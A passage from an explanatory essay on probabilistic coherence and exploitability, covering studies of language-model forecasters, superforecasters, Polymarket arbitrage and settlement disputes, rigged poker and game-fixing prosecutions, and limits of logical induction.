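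Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models do better at both tasks. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 and 0.38. Coherence predicted accuracy slightly better than the exam did, but with fewer than 15 combinations of model and prompt, this is weak evidence that coherence predicts anything beyond what general ability does.

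### Newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, and the model answered each in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

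In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 81.67% to either happening. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. By the minimax theorem, this profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, so making them coherent would require changing at least one by at least 1.1 percentage points.

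The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking of models by coherence closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But exploitability varied a hundredfold, while accuracy varied little, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so a better model can be only slightly more accurate than the others. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

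Coherence also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when they added a note that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. When they asked all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

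*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simpler checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains of outcomes in which each implies the next. Whether a model looks coherent can therefore depend on which bets the researchers include.

### How many bets a test covers

Adding questions to a test cannot reduce the guaranteed profit, since the trader can ignore the new ones. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would rise sharply on the same day, the trader's profit went up. A test on a limited list of bets gives a lower limit on exploitability, as do the attackers that researchers use against poker programs, so a score of zero does not show that a forecaster is safe against other bets.

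Fifty yes-or-no claims can be true or false in up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion, and nobody knows an efficient way to check in general whether a large set of probabilities is coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes limiting how many related claims the trader may bet on at once. A trader limited to two claims can catch someone who gives different probabilities to two phrasings of the same claim. A trader limited to three can also catch someone whose probabilities for A, B and "A and B" are inconsistent when taken together. With a higher limit, the trader can catch everything it could before and possibly more, and the check is feasible for any fixed limit.

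These traders are much weaker than those in logical induction, which can use any pattern that an efficient program can find. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks, including the one for negation. This forecaster would lose without limit in the earlier example of sentences that are alternately provable and disprovable. Even a perfect score on all these tests would not show that a forecaster resembles a logical inductor.

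A model can also pass a coherence test by being extremely confident. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Where the largest showed almost no incoherence, it was also almost completely certain of most of its answers. Such answers can be coherent but wrong, like the 99% forecast of rain on a dry day.

### Forcing forecasts to agree

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing the arbitrage. For each question, their program generated related questions, asked GPT-4o mini for all the probabilities, and replaced the original forecast with the price that the trader in their measure would have moved it to. They repeated this up to four times. After four rounds, the results on the news questions were:

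| Relation used for the adjustment | Average arbitrage over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The expected evidence relation requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by how likely B and not-B are. Adjusting forecasts for this relation made them more coherent and somewhat more accurate. Adjusting for negation reduced the arbitrage on negations from 0.036 to 0.004, but it doubled the arbitrage on one of the conditional checks and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy.

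This does not contradict de Finetti's theorem that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller total squared penalty whatever happens. The theorem concerns the total over all the related questions, while Paleka and colleagues scored only the adjusted forecast for the original question. Dragonevskiy's related result, that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones always improves their Brier score, also concerns the total.

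An example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows that making forecasts coherent can reduce their total error while making one of them worse. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote, but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. Suppose the true probabilities are 40% and 30%. The adjustment reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.04 to 0.025, but the forecast for the 1% margin, which was exactly right, is now off by 5 percentage points, so anyone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

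Yuan and colleagues then tested several ways of reconciling forecasts. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and had another model generate about six related questions for each. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them using web searches. Yuan and colleagues also trained a smaller model to read each group's forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning, then revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised inconsistency. The table compares this model with simpler methods and with versions of it that each lacked one component. The last column covers violations of the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 100%.

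| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
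| Trained model, ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

The two methods that produced perfect coherence did little for accuracy or harmed it. Removing the penalty for inconsistency made the trained model's forecasts much less coherent, but the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the trained model was almost as coherent, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Most of that gain therefore seems to have come from weighing the evidence in the reasoning, with coherence contributing little by itself.

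In Dragonevskiy's training experiments, too, coherence and accuracy were compatible, but improving one was not enough to improve the other. He trained models against a trader that profited from their inconsistencies, and in half of the runs the models settled on uninformative answers. When he also rewarded calibration, the models became more coherent without losing accuracy.

### Predictable changes of mind

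A trader can also profit from how a forecast changes over time. Suppose a forecaster says 60%, and the trader has noticed that similar forecasts rise to 70% on average a week later. The trader can buy a ticket at 60 cents and sell it a week later for an average of 70 cents, without waiting to see whether the event happens. This is not a Dutch book, because the forecast on any one question might fall. But if the pattern continues, the trader will make about 10 cents per question in the long run.

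Someone who expects their own probability to rise should raise it now. For example, a doctor might expect to be 90% sure of a diagnosis if a test is positive and 30% sure if it is negative. If the doctor thinks both results are equally likely, they should be 60% sure before the test. Under what statisticians call the martingale property, a person's present probability equals the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

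He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for violations in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, about contested opinions from an online debating forum, and about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim at each stage, from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results:

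change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the initial belief does not help predict the change. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on forecasting questions, it was 0.076 per step of reasoning, so the gap between a belief that started at 80% and one that started at 20% should widen by about 4.6 percentage points per step on average.

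A reasoner can get a positive score without violating the martingale property by its own probabilities. A coherent but timid forecaster might give 60% to events that happen 80% of the time. As good evidence came in, its forecasts would tend to rise and become more accurate, and an outsider who knew about the timidity could predict the rise. However, He et al. found that scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions, which suggests that the models were mostly reinforcing their first impressions.

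This is a correlation between set-ups. He and colleagues allowed for differences between models, prompts and ways of reasoning, but they did not make beliefs less predictable while holding everything else fixed. They suggest training models to have lower scores as a further test. They also found no clear link with accuracy for the paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. The score covers only one simple betting strategy. A forecaster who gives different probabilities to different questions but never revises them scores zero, however inaccurate those probabilities are.

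### Coherent people

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) explains that psychologists who study human judgement distinguish coherence, which is obeying the rules of logic and probability, from correspondence, which is agreeing with the facts. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about the rules of probability also made more accurate forecasts. Questionnaire scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured.

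Accuracy and coherence may have common causes. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers et al. (2015) studied the most accurate participants in a multi-year forecasting tournament. They found support for four explanations of these participants' success: cognitive ability and style, skill at the task, motivation, and a stimulating environment. Any of these could also make someone more coherent. For instance, a motivated forecaster is more likely to read the news carefully and to check that the probabilities add up.

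Coherence can be useful for combining forecasts even if it is linked to accuracy only through a common cause. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) weighted people's forecasts by how coherent their answers to related questions were. Suppose Ann gives an event 70% and its negation 30%, while Ben gives the event 40% and its negation 90%. Ben's answers add up to 130%, which suggests that he was careless or confused. A simple average of their forecasts for the event is 55%, but giving Ann three times Ben's weight raises it to 62.5%. The method needs no record of either person's accuracy, so it works even for questions whose answers will not be known for decades.

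Researchers had already found that such weights improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a much larger test, with nearly half a million probability estimates by about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. The researchers compared two methods of adjusting the forecasts towards a single coherent set. One treated all the forecasters equally, and the other gave more weight to those who seemed more credible, judged partly by their coherence. The weighted method was significantly more accurate. Since both methods made the forecasts coherent, the extra accuracy came from identifying the better forecasters.

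## Real markets and card games: when the rules are not closed

In the experiments on forecasters, every question had an agreed answer, and no forecaster could influence it. Poker researchers likewise assume that the cards are random, that players see only their own, and that the rules determine what everyone wins. When people bet real money, some profit by making these assumptions false.

### Poker with a rigged shuffler

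In October 2025 US prosecutors charged 31 people over illegal poker games, mostly Texas hold'em, in which cheats allegedly knew who held the best hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleged in *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families* that altered shuffling machines read every card in the deck. Because cards are dealt in a fixed order, the machines could work out which player would win. They sent the result to an accomplice elsewhere, who phoned it to a player at the table known as the "Quarterback". The Quarterback signalled to the other cheats, for instance by touching certain chips. Prosecutors also described an X-ray table and contact lenses for reading marked cards, and put the victims' losses at $7 million or more. One man lost $1.8 million at a game in Manhattan, according to The East Hampton Star (2025).

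According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment*, the victims believed they were playing on equal footing, but everyone else at the table was on the cheating team.

The case is still going on. Six defendants had pleaded guilty by June 2026 (DeStefano, 2026, *Prosecutors in sprawling mob gambling case*). In July, prosecutors indicated that 13 defendants would plead guilty, which left more than a dozen who could still go to trial (DeStefano, 2026, *Guilty pleas expected in rigged poker game case, court records show*). The best-known defendant, the former basketball coach Chauncey Billups, denies any wrongdoing. His trial is due in March 2027 (Adams, 2026, *Chauncey Billups’ Trial Delayed Until March 2027*).

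An equilibrium strategy does not protect against this kind of cheating. Suppose, in a version of the small game, that John holds a king and Tom is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. Each puts £1 in the pot. Tom may then bet another £1, and John may call or fold. In equilibrium, Tom always bets with the ace and bluffs with a third of his queens, and he wins 33p per hand on average. John cannot reduce this while Tom's card is hidden. If John can see the card, he folds to every ace and calls every bluff. Tom then wins £1 with the ace but loses an average of £1.33 with the queen, so he loses about 17p per hand. If Tom knew that John could see his card, he could break even by never bluffing.

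Tom's strategy had zero exploitability in the game he thought he was playing. The calculation covered everything John could do without seeing the card, but cheating gave John new strategies. Poker programs lost in a similar way to bet sizes missing from their abstractions. Researchers knew to test those bets because the rules of poker specify them, but the rules don't mention a shuffling machine that reads cards.

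Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader, uses the term "ludic fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if it had the known odds of a game. His book *The Black Swan* (2007) describes a casino with elaborate systems for managing gambling risks and catching cheats. One of its largest losses came when a tiger maimed the star of its show.

An omission alone is not a reason to reject an ordinary forecast, because every model leaves something out and a forecast can ignore rare events and still be about right most of the time. The casino's calculations about roulette, for example, were correct despite what its risk models left out. This defence is weaker for worst-case guarantees because, unlike the tiger in the casino example, a cheat deliberately looks for whatever the other players have failed to consider. Some protection requires no model. A player who brings only £100 to the table and refuses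 to borrow cannot lose more than that, however the cheats read the cards.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Prediction markets are the closest real counterpart to a reasoner who posts prices for bets. On Polymarket, the best-known crypto-based one, people trade "Yes" and "No" shares in questions about future events. When a question settles, one kind of share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, so if a Yes and a No together cost 95 cents, anyone who buys both makes 5 cents.

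Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, measured how much money traders made from such inconsistencies. They studied markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. A public blockchain records Polymarket's trades, so they could go through 86 million bids and group those that each account made within about an hour. They counted a profit whenever an account had put together a set of shares that was certain, or nearly certain, to pay more than it cost. The total was about $39.6 million:

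- about $10.6 million from the Yes and No shares of single questions
- about $29 million from the different outcomes of one event, such as the candidates in an election
- about $95,000 from separate but logically related markets

The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions.

The small sum from related markets does not show that their prices were consistent. A language model searched for related markets among 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. It classified 1,576 pairs as dependent, but only 13 survived further checks. These pairs offered chances for arbitrage, mostly when there was little money in the market.

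The total also depends on what counts as arbitrage. A trader might buy Yes at 40 cents, then buy No at 50 cents half an hour later, after a news report. The trader took a real risk in between, but with a one-hour window the 10 cents still counts as arbitrage. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $1.12 million, although they included trades on events listed up to the end of 2025. They considered only events with several outcomes and, for the main strategy they studied, counted only shares that a trader had acquired within about ten seconds of using them.

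Neither total would count as exploitation in logical induction, because both are finite. The totals also don't show that any one person was incoherent. Different people set the prices of different shares, and each may have been coherent, like the married couple in Christensen's example who bet from a joint account.

Gebele and colleagues also found one reason some inconsistencies last. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win an election. A No share on A and a No share on B together pay one dollar if A or B wins and two dollars if C wins. A dollar in cash plus a Yes share on C pays the same. Polymarket lets traders swap the two No shares for the dollar and the Yes share at any time, but it doesn't offer the reverse swap. In samples of orders from April and May 2026, mispricing was much more common in the direction that would need the reverse swap. Nearly all of the $1.12 million came from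 using the swap, and only $32,000 from buying a complete set of shares to hold until the event settled.

Buying shares ties up money until the market settles. Suppose Yes shares on A, B and C cost 97 cents altogether, and the election is a year away. Buying all three earns 3 cents, or about 3.1%, which is less than a savings account paying 4% would earn. Traders can see that the three probabilities don't add up to 100%, but they have no financial reason to correct them.

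### Prices that are wrong but safe

A price can be wrong even if nobody can profit from correcting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with housing in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Someone who thinks a company's shares are overpriced can sell them short, which means borrowing some, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. There is no practical way to do this with a house. If optimistic buyers pay £500,000 for houses that will be worth £300,000 in two years, a sceptic can refuse to buy but can't make money from being right, and so does little to bring the price down. If the same houses were far too cheap, anyone who knew it could profit by buying one, so a lack of opportunities for profit rules out severe underpricing but not overpricing.

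Logical induction would have the same gap if traders could only buy. A reasoner could price every sentence at a dollar, even contradictions, and no trader could profit. Garrabrant and colleagues close this gap by letting traders sell shares they do not own. These traders also pay no fees and forgo no interest on their money, so they can profit from even a tiny mispricing if it keeps recurring. In a real market, the absence of easy profits is much weaker evidence that prices are accurate.

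### Who decides what happened

A Polymarket share pays according to the official answer to its question, which is not always the true one. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trades. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this market as an example of a failed settlement. There was no qualifying agreement, but the market settled as Yes, so people who had correctly bought No lost their money.

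Many of Polymarket's questions settle through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer, it stands. If somebody does, the holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on it. Liu and colleagues point out that there is no independent check on the result. This creates an opportunity for fraud. Suppose an event has clearly not happened, and Yes shares have fallen to 2 cents. An attacker can buy 100,000 of them for $2,000 and collect $100,000 if the vote wrongly settles on Yes. Voters normally vote for the truth because it is the obvious answer to agree on. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that they may be afraid to do so if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early.

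Some disputes are about what the question means. In June 2026 traders had $345 million at stake in a market about peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the decision went to the token holders, nine of whom controlled half the votes. More facts about the agreement might not have resolved the dispute, because people could know exactly what the two governments had signed and still disagree about what "permanent" meant.

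A market's possible outcomes can also leave out what actually happens. Saguillo and colleagues mention a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. Polymarket's rules allowed only one outcome to be true. This was a very simple case of non-realizability, because none of the possible settlements matched the real result.

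Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that settled through UMA. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues examined arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. But people usually keep trading after a dispute begins, and a price of 60 cents may then be a forecast of how the token holders will vote. To learn about the event from that price, someone would have to know a good deal about the voters.

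Liu and colleagues propose a second stage of review. Voters would put up money as a guarantee, and anyone who thought a vote was wrong could pay a deposit to have a trusted reviewer examine it. Voters who supported an incorrect answer would lose their guarantee. To make fraud unprofitable, the guarantees needed to control a vote must be worth at least as much as an attacker could gain from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is worth $2 million and a simple majority decides, voters must put up at least $4 million in total. The calculation must include any gains outside the system, which *SoK* warns can exceed the cost of an attack. The proposal still depends on an honest reviewer.

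### Betting on an event you can change

A bettor can also change the event itself instead of influencing the judge. In October 2026 Shane Hennen, a professional bettor from Las Vegas, pleaded guilty to charges over fixed basketball games, according to 107.5 The Game's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026). One way to fix a game is point-shaving, in which players deliberately fall short of the margin people are betting on, so their team may still win, but by too little. Hennen admitted seven counts, and prosecutors place him at the centre of a scheme involving American college teams and Chinese professional basketball, according to Tupikova's *Shane Hennen Pleads Guilty* (2026). Prosecutors in the poker case also accuse him of supplying cheating equipment.

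Eric Earnest, another defendant in the poker case, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud the following week but denied getting inside information from Billups, as Rothstein (2026) reported in *Co-defendant denies Billups gave him info, pleads guilty in NBA gambling case*. He also pleaded guilty in a case about rigged bets on individual players' performances, according to Law360's *NBA Bettor Pleads Out, Rozier And Pal Seek Separate Trials*.

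Losing to a bettor who has fixed the game is poor evidence of bad reasoning. Suppose a bookmaker gives a team a 50% chance of winning by more than six points, and all the public evidence supports that figure. Someone who has paid one of its players to miss shots can bet against the team and win almost every time. The bookmaker could not have found a better figure by thinking harder about basketball. It would do better to notice which customers win too often and limit their stakes or stop taking their bets. A logical inductor can't do this, because it must trade with everyone at its posted prices.

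### A judge that nobody can bribe

Logical induction avoids these problems because of its subject matter. The deductive process lists only what a formal theory proves. Traders can only bet, and no bet can change what the theory proves. Sentences about the reasoner's own prices are a partial exception, because traders' orders influence those prices. But the criterion defines exploitation relative to a given sequence of prices.

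An ordinary betting market could never pay out on a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves. Logical induction still gives such bets a value, as in the earlier example of a trader who pays $5 in total for ten shares in each of two undecidable sentences. If we call the sentences A and B, there are four possible worlds:

| World | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | $0 | −$5 |
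| Only A is true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only B is true | $10 | +$5 |
| Both are true | $20 | +$15 |

A proof of "A or B" eliminates the first row, so the trader's worst case changes from a loss of $5 to a gain of $5, even though no proof will ever show which of the other rows is correct. The trader can use the gain to back further bets. Similarly, in Polymarket's real-money market, two No shares on rival candidates are certain to pay at least a dollar, and the swap lets their owner collect that dollar before the election.

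A reasoner about the physical world would need something in place of the list of proofs, most obviously a record of observations. The algorithm uses only the part of the list that has appeared so far, so a designer could add a sentence whenever a sensor reported something. But sentences are never removed from the list. If a faulty thermometer adds "it was 30 degrees at noon" on a day when it was 20, the true world is ruled out permanently, and traders who bet on the correct temperature lose their money, like the people who bought No on the mineral deal.

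The designer could be more careful and record only "the thermometer showed 30 degrees", which is true even if the thermometer is faulty. Then no sentence about the temperature itself ever settles. Bets on the temperature would still have a guaranteed value if the list also included a sentence such as "this thermometer is never more than two degrees out", just as "A or B" guaranteed the value of the trader's shares. But someone has to choose such sentences, and may choose false ones. Without any such sentence, the reasoner could forever remain confident that the thermometer was broken, much as a logical inductor can forever doubt that arithmetic is consistent.

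Influence on outcomes would be a problem too. The traders inside such a reasoner are programs, so they can't pay a basketball player, but they can affect the world through the reasoner's decisions. Imagine a baker who uses such a market to forecast sales and bakes as many loaves as it predicts. If wealthy traders push the forecast down to 50, the baker bakes 50 and sells 50. The traders win their bets, and sales match the forecast every day, even if 100 people wanted bread. To discover the mistake, the baker would sometimes have to ignore the forecast, bake 100 loaves, and risk throwing half of them away.
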